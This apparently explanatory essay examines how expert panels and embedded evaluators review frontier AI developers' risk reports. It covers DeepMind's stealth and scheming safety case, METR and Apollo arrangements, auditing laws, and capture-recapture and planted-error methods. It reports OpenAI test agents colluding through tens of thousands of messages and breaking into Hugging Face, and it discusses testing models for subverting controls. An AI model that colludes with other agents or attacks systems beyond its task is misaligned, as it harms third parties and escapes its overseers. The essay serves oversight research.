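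The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. The tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use.

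At the end of the project, the reviewers returned to their first list of doubts and found a few significant ones that they had not developed. For instance, the safety case assumed that a model either can or cannot scheme, though a model might be partly able to. None of the six reviewers had an obvious reason to withhold this point, so concerns can also get lost when reviewers simply divide up the work. They noticed the omissions only because they had kept the list. They also found that members with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance identified more problems on first reading, which supports appointing specialists.

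All six reviewers relied on DeepMind's account of its tests and did not test the model themselves, so an error in the reported scores could have misled the whole team. They reduced their dependence on DeepMind by looking for counterexamples and reading the studies it cited. Because they used public documents, they had nothing to redact, but DeepMind may have had internal records that answered some of their objections. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft, but the main text of the review does not mention a reply.

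These reviewers had no confidential access to lose, but they still tried to keep their criticism constructive because they worried that publishing it might discourage developers from sharing safety cases. They did report important gaps. Their list of initial doubts gives outsiders some idea of what members thought before the discussion, but it does not show who raised each doubt or whether anyone disagreed with the final text.

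### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The investigators first had two days at OpenAI's offices, then OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That is at most 18 person-days on site, compared with about four person-months for the public paper on Gemini.

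The investigators had far more to read. METR's August 2026 report on the incident found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The three investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident.

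Because there were only three investigators, each had little reason to leave a concern to someone else. But none of them could report a message they hadn't read if the AI summary had also left it out. If all three relied on the same AI agents, they also shared a source of information. A second group could have estimated how much the agents missed by reading a random sample of the messages.

Mother Jones does not report what OpenAI asked the investigators to remove or whether they disagreed among themselves. OpenAI has since worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring systems and invited METR to look for misbehaviour that existing monitors may have missed. This suggests OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it does not show which of the investigators' recommendations OpenAI adopted.

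### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators with "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun giving one organisation this access, while OpenAI had announced a narrower arrangement.

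Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started to receive employee-level access and would publish its own risk assessments. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs puts the team at six people and argues that this is too few to audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and still leave much unread.

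The earlier illustration gives his view some support, since the best panel had far more than six members when flaws were hard to notice. But METR can check a few important claims thoroughly, which would raise the chance of noticing flaws in them. Whether six people are enough therefore depends on how much METR tries to cover.

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include financial independence and a ban on holding its shares. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is in tension with the requirement for financial independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. An Accenture employee who finds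 a serious problem risks annoying both the developer and colleagues who sell to it or with it. The nonprofits with which Anthropic has discussed pilots would use their own money.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training that rewards a model for good results). It may set its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work and judges that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's September promise.

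Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme, has published more about the conditions of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This arrangement is firmer than METR's informal understanding with Anthropic in 2025.

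Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that most attempts at the autonomy test ended because time ran out. Apollo could publish this after checking the test records. Without access to the records, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and its effect on the conclusions.

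An OpenAI engineer might not speak to Apollo at all, because OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports these terms and a complaint by Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. But an employee who fears for her job may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation. In this respect, METR had better terms at Anthropic in 2025, when it could arrange interviews privately.

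Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, negotiated a six-week pilot with OpenAI, to begin in early December. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access will not be comparable to an employee's. Transluce will accept no payment beyond computing power, equipment and workspace, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

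OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening could also keep out a known critic. Transluce has promised to report when its requests for access are refused, but the promise does not mention rejected team members. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found the short time limit in a test of such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

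If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee. The published terms include no similar procedure for an assessor who disagrees with the rest of Transluce's team, so that assessor would have to rely on Transluce's own rules.

OpenAI's four assessors will examine overlapping subjects by different methods, which makes it less likely that one mistaken test will mislead them all. Dividing the work also creates a new version of the volunteer's dilemma. Apollo might notice a weakness in a test but not report it, assuming that Transluce was examining it. The assessors could prevent this by exchanging lists of concerns, if their confidentiality agreements allow it.

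### Panels that assess the whole field

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, appointed by the General Assembly on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve in a personal capacity and summarise research for governments, but do not judge whether a particular model is ready for release. Forty members can bring expertise that a team of six would lack, which is useful with so much material to cover. But each member can also expect someone else to check a given claim, and criticism of the panel's preliminary report suggests that many of those claims may rely on evidence from the same developers.

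The International AI Safety Report relies on an expert advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Panel members comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers control the text. A member with a concern therefore has to persuade the writers rather than a majority of the panel. This should make it easier for a doubt held by one member to influence the report, since a writer can act on one good comment. A nominee may still hesitate to raise a point that embarrasses the government that nominated her. The published report does not show how many comments the writers rejected.

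The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 members. The European Commission selects them, and they must be independent of AI developers. The panel can alert the Commission to risks from a general-purpose model and can ask the Commission to request information from the developer. The Commission may also appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. It could, for example, choose five members with the right skills, and each would know that only four others were reviewing the model. How well this works will depend on how the Commission chooses the team and whether team members may publish a dissent.

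The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades developers on their safety practices. The institute appointed fewer than ten reviewers for each of the 2024 and 2025 editions. The reviewers worked separately, grading companies on public information and the companies' survey answers, and the institute averaged their grades. Working separately keeps reviewers from copying one another, but averaging can hide disagreement, since a C could mean that everyone chose C or that half chose A and half chose F. The reviewers also read the same evidence, so a company that overstated its precautions in public could mislead all of them.

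These large bodies are not fully independent of one another either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has graded companies for the index and contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes agreement between the bodies weaker evidence. Experts who serve on several bodies also have to consider what the same few colleagues will think of them each time.

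### The arrangements side by side

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026. "Unclear" means that the public accounts discussed above do not settle the point.

| Body | Members | Who appoints and pays them | What they see | What they may publish | Whether dissent is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic | A "small team" | METR's own staff; payment not stated | Full draft, private records, one employee interview | Their own text, after Anthropic checks it for secrets | No, one joint verdict |
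| METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic | Five authors in March | METR's own staff; payment unclear | Full report and other private material | Separate reviews of the original and revised versions | No, one joint verdict |
| Review of DeepMind's safety case | 6 | Outside researchers; payment not stated | Public documents | Everything, after DeepMind has a chance to comment | Only a list of initial doubts, without names |
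| Hugging Face investigation | 3 | Two from METR, one from another nonprofit; payment unclear | Incident records, with six days on site | Their findings; redaction rules unclear | Unclear |
| METR inside Anthropic | Reportedly 6 | METR's own staff; payment unclear | "Employee-like" access | Their own risk assessments | Unclear |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | 6 | Apollo's own staff; payment unclear | Selected models and data, and approved employees | Two reports, without confidential evidence | Unclear |
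| Transluce inside OpenAI | Unclear | Transluce's staff, with OpenAI's approval; no fee | Selected models, tests and records | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | No published rule |
| UN scientific panel | 40 | UN General Assembly; payment unclear | Mainly published evidence | Reports to governments | Unclear |
| International AI Safety Report advisory panel | More than 30 | Governments and international organisations; payment unclear | Drafts and published research | Comments to the writers, who control the text | Unclear |
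| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 | European Commission; payment unclear | Developers' information, through the Commission | Alerts and advice to the Commission | Unclear |
| AI Safety Index | Fewer than 10 in 2024 and 2025 | Future of Life Institute; payment unclear | Public information and survey answers | The institute publishes average grades | Only as part of an average |

METR appears in more of these rows than any other organisation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The report includes a standard statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement is easy to write, and readers can learn from it whether missing evidence matters.

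Working with several developers lets METR compare them and makes it less dependent on any one. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it should have little need for fees from developers. But it still needs their permission to see unreleased models. If METR's methods have a blind spot, all its reviews may share it, so a regulator who reads that METR was satisfied with three companies should not treat this as three independent opinions.

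### Proposals and laws on auditing

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, the leading developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. The companies seem to count embedded evaluators towards the promise of an auditor. However, an auditor normally checks a company against a published standard, and an evaluator without one can describe problems but cannot rule that a company has failed.

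In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors make a limited check over a fixed period. At the highest, they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive them. Readers could then tell how much scrutiny an audit involved. For example, a clean result from Transluce's six weeks of selected access would be weaker evidence than one from a team that had watched a model throughout its training.

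The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives developers a larger role. It treats outside assessments as a supplement to developers' own and largely lets developers decide when one is useful and what it should cover. This approach is quicker to arrange and suits developers who need a specialist to answer one technical question. But a developer that decides what an outsider examines can leave out its weakest evidence, perhaps without meaning to. In the running case, the developer might commission an excellent review of its safeguards and never ask anyone to review the autonomy test.

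To limit that freedom, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute each one in public. The developer would still write the claims, but an evaluator could not quietly skip a weak one. For the autonomy test, the claim might be that the model cannot complete a certain task even with ten hours and the best available tools. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point and warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore the findings.

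State law has so far required less than Brundage and colleagues want. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required annual independent audits. The law that California passed in 2025 instead requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by describing a narrow review on its own terms. Neither the bill nor the law specified how many experts should sit on a panel or whether a member could publish a dissent, so for now a doubting member's protection depends on the contract she signs.

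## Checking whether concerns came out: a worked design

The law leaves the number of experts open, so an organiser who finds twelve suitable people has to decide whether to put them all on one panel. In the earlier illustration, each member has a 30% chance of noticing a real flaw and loses 0.2 by reporting it. A single panel of twelve discloses the flaw only 83% of the time, because members who notice it may leave the reporting to others.

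Suppose the organiser forms four separate panels of three instead. A member who notices the flaw now has only two colleagues to rely on. Even if both report everything they notice, there is a 49% chance that neither will mention it. She would stay silent only if that chance were below 20%, so everyone who notices the flaw reports it. The flaw then stays hidden only if all twelve members miss it, and the chance of disclosure is 1 − 0.7¹², or 98.6%.

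| Loss from speaking | One panel of twelve | Two panels of six | Four panels of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 98% | 98.6% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 81% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 41% | 74% |

Splitting the members into smaller panels helps most when they have a lot to lose by speaking up. By this measure, twelve people working alone would do at least as well as four panels of three, but a member with a suspicion would have nobody to discuss it with.

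### When separate panels stop being separate

The calculation holds only if members treat their own panel's report as the only one that matters. If they expect the organiser to act on a concern whichever panel lists it, each member can again rely on eleven others to report it, and the chance of disclosure falls back to 83%. Partial reliance does less harm. Members may think there is some chance that a concern listed only by another panel will have the same effect as one listed by their own. If they all put that chance below about 62%, they still report whatever they notice. If they put it at 80%, the chance of disclosure is 93%.

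In such a small field, the organiser could not hide the other panels for long, but can tell members beforehand that the regulator will receive each panel's list under that panel's name, along with the merged version.

A shared source is harder to deal with. Suppose the risk report has a one-in-five chance of omitting the time limit. If all four panels read only that report, the chance of disclosure drops to 79%, however the organiser divides the members. If each panel works from a different main source, such as the raw test records or an independent test, and each source has its own one-in-five chance of omitting the limit, the chance of disclosure is 95%.

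Evidence from software inspections, in which people read code or design documents to find defects, suggests that extra readers may add less than these figures imply. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes an experiment by Porter and colleagues in which four inspectors did little better than two. In the illustration, by contrast, going from two readers to four raises the chance that someone notices the flaw from 51% to 76%, so the 98.6% figure is probably a best case.

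### Sharing out specialists and merging the reports

Suppose the twelve include four people who have run autonomy tests, four who know about safeguards and four statisticians. The organiser can put one of each on every panel. Drawing lots within each group prevents anyone from arranging a friendly panel. Each tester then knows that she is the only person on her panel likely to question the time limit.

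If there are only two testers, they should sit on different panels. The other two panels could send them written questions, but a tester who answers questions from several panels becomes a source they share. Two panels of six, with one tester each, might be simpler, and this lowers the chance of disclosure by less than one percentage point when the cost is 0.2.

| Stage | Who takes part | Record for later checks |
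|---|---|---|
| Reading | Each member alone | Twelve sealed reports |
| Separate meetings | Four panels of three | Four lists of concerns, with a reason for each one dropped |
| Merging | Two people from outside the panels | One list, linked to the original wording |
| Joint meeting | All twelve members, with the developer answering questions | The developer's answers and the panel's response to each concern |
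| Vote | All twelve members at the same moment | Votes and written reasons |

The twelve members act as one panel for the last two stages, following the meeting procedure described earlier. By then their concerns are already on the list.

The developer should not choose or pay the people who merge the reports. One person working alone could undo much of the benefit, since omitting one concern in ten would cut the chance of disclosure from 98.6% to 89%. If two people work separately with that same omission rate, their omissions are unrelated, and the merged report includes every concern that either of them kept, the chance stays at about 98%.

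Merging also takes judgement, because two panels may describe the same flaw differently. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used data from inspections in which one defect could show up in several places. Two people had to consolidate the inspectors' lists so that no defect was counted more than once. In an AI risk review, the people who merge the lists should send the result back to all four panels so that members can object if their point has disappeared or become vaguer.

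### Comparing the sealed reports with the final text

Before publication, an auditor who took no part in the review can check the final text for each concern in the sealed reports and mark it as kept, weakened, answered or vanished. A member's concern that the one-hour limit may have lowered the score counts as weakened if the final text contains only a general call for more testing. A concern counts as answered only if the panel recorded a reason for setting it aside, for instance that the test records show few attempts running out of time.

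Suppose the sealed reports contain 23 different concerns. The final text covers 15 of them, the panel recorded why another five were mistaken, and the other three are unaccounted for. The auditor asks the panel to restore those three or explain why it left them out. Comparing 23 with 15 would exaggerate the problem, because dismissing mistaken concerns is part of the panel's job.

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case made a similar comparison and found significant doubts that they had never developed. But this check cannot recover a concern that a member was afraid to write down. If all the members censored their own sealed reports, the auditor would find no concerns missing.

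### Estimating what the panels missed

The organiser can use capture-recapture, a method from wildlife research, to estimate how many flaws nobody reported. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If most are, the population is probably small. In a review, two panels replace the two catches, and a flaw that both panels list is like an animal caught twice.

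Suppose one panel lists 12 valid concerns, another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second panel found half of the first panel's concerns, so it presumably finds about half of all the flaws. If its own 10 concerns are half of the total, the total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The two panels found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so they missed about 4 of the 20.

Briand, El Emam and Freimut explain the reasoning behind the formula in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*. If there are N flaws and the panels have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of finding each one, they will on average list Np₁ and Np₂ flaws, with Np₁p₂ in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives N. This assumes that the panels work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find.

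With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. An overlap of 5 concerns between the panels would give an estimate of 7 missed flaws, and an overlap of 7 would give only 2. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single figure. A standard approximation gives a range here from 16 flaws, the number already found, to about 25 in total.

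The organiser must also remove mistaken concerns before applying the formula. If each panel had listed three more concerns that were wrong, the formula would give 15 × 13 / 6, or 32.5.

Shared sources make the estimate too low, because they lead both panels to the same flaws. Suppose a risk report has 20 flaws. The developer's summary makes ten of them obvious, so each panel finds each of those 90% of the time. It finds each of the other ten only 20% of the time. On average, each panel lists 11 flaws, and 8.5 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of 14.2, and the panels have found 13.5 between them, so they seem to have missed less than one flaw. In fact they have missed between six and seven. The estimate also leaves out any flaw that neither panel could have found in its documents.

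Specialisation has the opposite effect. If one panel studies the autonomy test and the other studies the safeguards, they will have few concerns in common and the estimate will be too high. The organiser should therefore apply the formula only to the parts of the risk report that both panels read.

### How software inspectors have used the method

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected. The documents had between 15 and 29 known defects, so the researchers could compare the estimates with the actual numbers. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version met the study's standard for accuracy, which was a typical error of no more than 20% and no extreme overestimates. With three inspectors, the best version's estimates were typically 27% too low.

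This favours using the lists from all four panels. The study recommends a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. With four lists, its simplest form takes the number of different concerns found and adds three quarters of the number that appear on only one list. Suppose the four panels list 18 different valid concerns between them, and 8 of those appear on only one list. The estimated total is 18 + 8 × ¾, or 24, so the panels missed about six.

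El-Emam and Laitenberger set an easier test for estimates from two inspectors, asking only whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. If a team has found 20 of 30 defects, it has found 67% of them, but if it estimates the total at 24, it will believe it has found 83%. With a target of 57%, the team will still be right to stop, because both percentages are above the target.

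They simulated 48 combinations of inspectors and defects, with 1,000 inspections of each. The best version for two inspectors is Chapman's, which replaces the simple formula with (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of items on both. It gives 19.4 in the example above and still works when no item is on both lists. It led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice. But when the two inspectors were good enough to reach the target anyway, it did no better than the usual practice, and sometimes worse.

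Researchers at Bell Labs were the first to apply the method to inspections of software requirements and designs. They did not know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Telecommunications projects later used it too. But Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most of the software research had evaluated the estimates and that more experience of applying them was still needed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that the method underestimated the remaining faults. They proposed a correction based on past experience, but AI panels have hardly any. An organiser could still use a high estimate as a reason to order another review, but should not take a low one as proof that the panels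 found nearly everything.

### Planting known errors

An organiser can measure more directly what reviewers miss by putting errors into a document and counting how many the reviewers report. The BMJ, a medical journal, has tried this with its peer reviewers. In an experiment reported in 1998, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average.

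*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a later trial with 607 reviewers and three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of them, or 29% to 33%. This is close to the invented 30% in the panel illustration, though medical papers are much shorter than most risk reports.

Training helped a little. In the trial's first report, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), reviewers who had studied a training package found an average of 3.14 major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. About six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for reviewers' earlier scores. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, likewise concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

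An average detection rate can hide large differences between errors. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of spotting each error, twelve independent reviewers would together find 98% of the errors. If the chance were 50% for half the errors and 8% for the other half, the average would still be 29%, but the twelve reviewers would find only 82%. An organiser should therefore look at which errors members missed as well as how many.

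Reviewers may also notice more than they report. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford, unknowingly took part in a BMJ test with eight planted errors. She recalled in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the journal wanted, but it never asked her to. Stopping early probably does not explain most of the missed errors. In the later trial, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, even though they had less reason to think they had already found enough to reject the paper.

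The 1998 experiment is also relevant to reputation, because the journal asked some reviewers to sign their reports. Reviewers asked to sign mentioned an average of 1.7 or 1.8 weaknesses, depending on whether they knew who had written the paper. The others mentioned 2.1 or 1.9. The differences were not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about named reviews, but a peer reviewer is unlikely to depend on the paper's authors for future work.

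Planted errors can also help estimate how many real flaws remain. If members find six of eight planted errors, they seem to find three quarters of the real flaws too. Finding 12 real flaws then suggests that there are 16 in all and that the panel missed four. But Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, the panel would have missed more than four.

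Testing people without their knowledge raises an ethical problem. In the 1998 experiment, one group of reviewers did not know they were in a study. In the later trial, an ethics committee had approved the plan, and reviewers had agreed to take part and knew which papers were in the study. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that knowing this could have made reviewers more careful or less careful. Some reviewers discovered that the papers were altered versions of published ones and looked harder for errors.

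Before the real review, the organiser could test members on a copy of an old report with errors planted in it. Planting them in a live report would be riskier, because a regulator might act on a false figure or the developer might waste days investigating it. Members would agree in advance to take such tests, an auditor would hold the list of errors, and everyone would see it before the real review began.

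The organiser can learn little about a particular panel from one trial run. A panel that finds such errors 80% of the time would find all five planted errors in a third of trials and three or fewer in about a quarter. A trial with no real developer involved is also a better test of whether experts notice errors than of whether they are willing to report them. To study willingness, the organiser could tell half of the panels, chosen at random, that the developer will read their lists, tell the other half that only the auditor will, and keep both promises. If the first group reported fewer errors over many trials, fear of the developer would be a likely reason.

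### Signs of failure

Unanimous sealed verdicts can be a warning sign during the review itself. If twelve members each judged a report correctly 75% of the time and made unrelated errors, their verdicts would all agree only about 3% of the time. Unanimity could mean that the evidence is unusually clear, that everyone relied on the same source, or that members wrote what they thought others expected.

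| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The panel agrees within minutes | Members settled their doubts while reading | The auditor looks for doubts in the sealed reports that nobody mentioned at the meeting |
| A member raises a concern only in private | She wants to check a fact before taking up everyone's time | The secretary offers to list it without her name, and asks again once she has checked |
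| Several sealed reports use identical wording | Members copied a phrase from the risk report or the form | The auditor searches those documents and, if the phrase is not there, asks whether members conferred or used the same AI model to summarise the evidence |
| The only tester writes nothing about the tests | She checked them and found no problem | The secretary asks her what she checked, including the time limit and the tools |
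| A concern disappears after the developer replies | The reply contained good new evidence | The auditor checks that the panel saw the evidence and recorded why it was enough |
| Members raise important concerns only at the joint meeting | Another panel's concern gave them a new idea | The auditor compares their earlier notes with what they said |

Several of these checks involve approaching one member, which could make her feel under suspicion. The auditor can avoid this by speaking to each of the twelve members in private after the vote and asking what she would have added if nobody could have traced it to her. If two or three mention the time limit and it is missing from the final text, the panel should meet again before it publishes.
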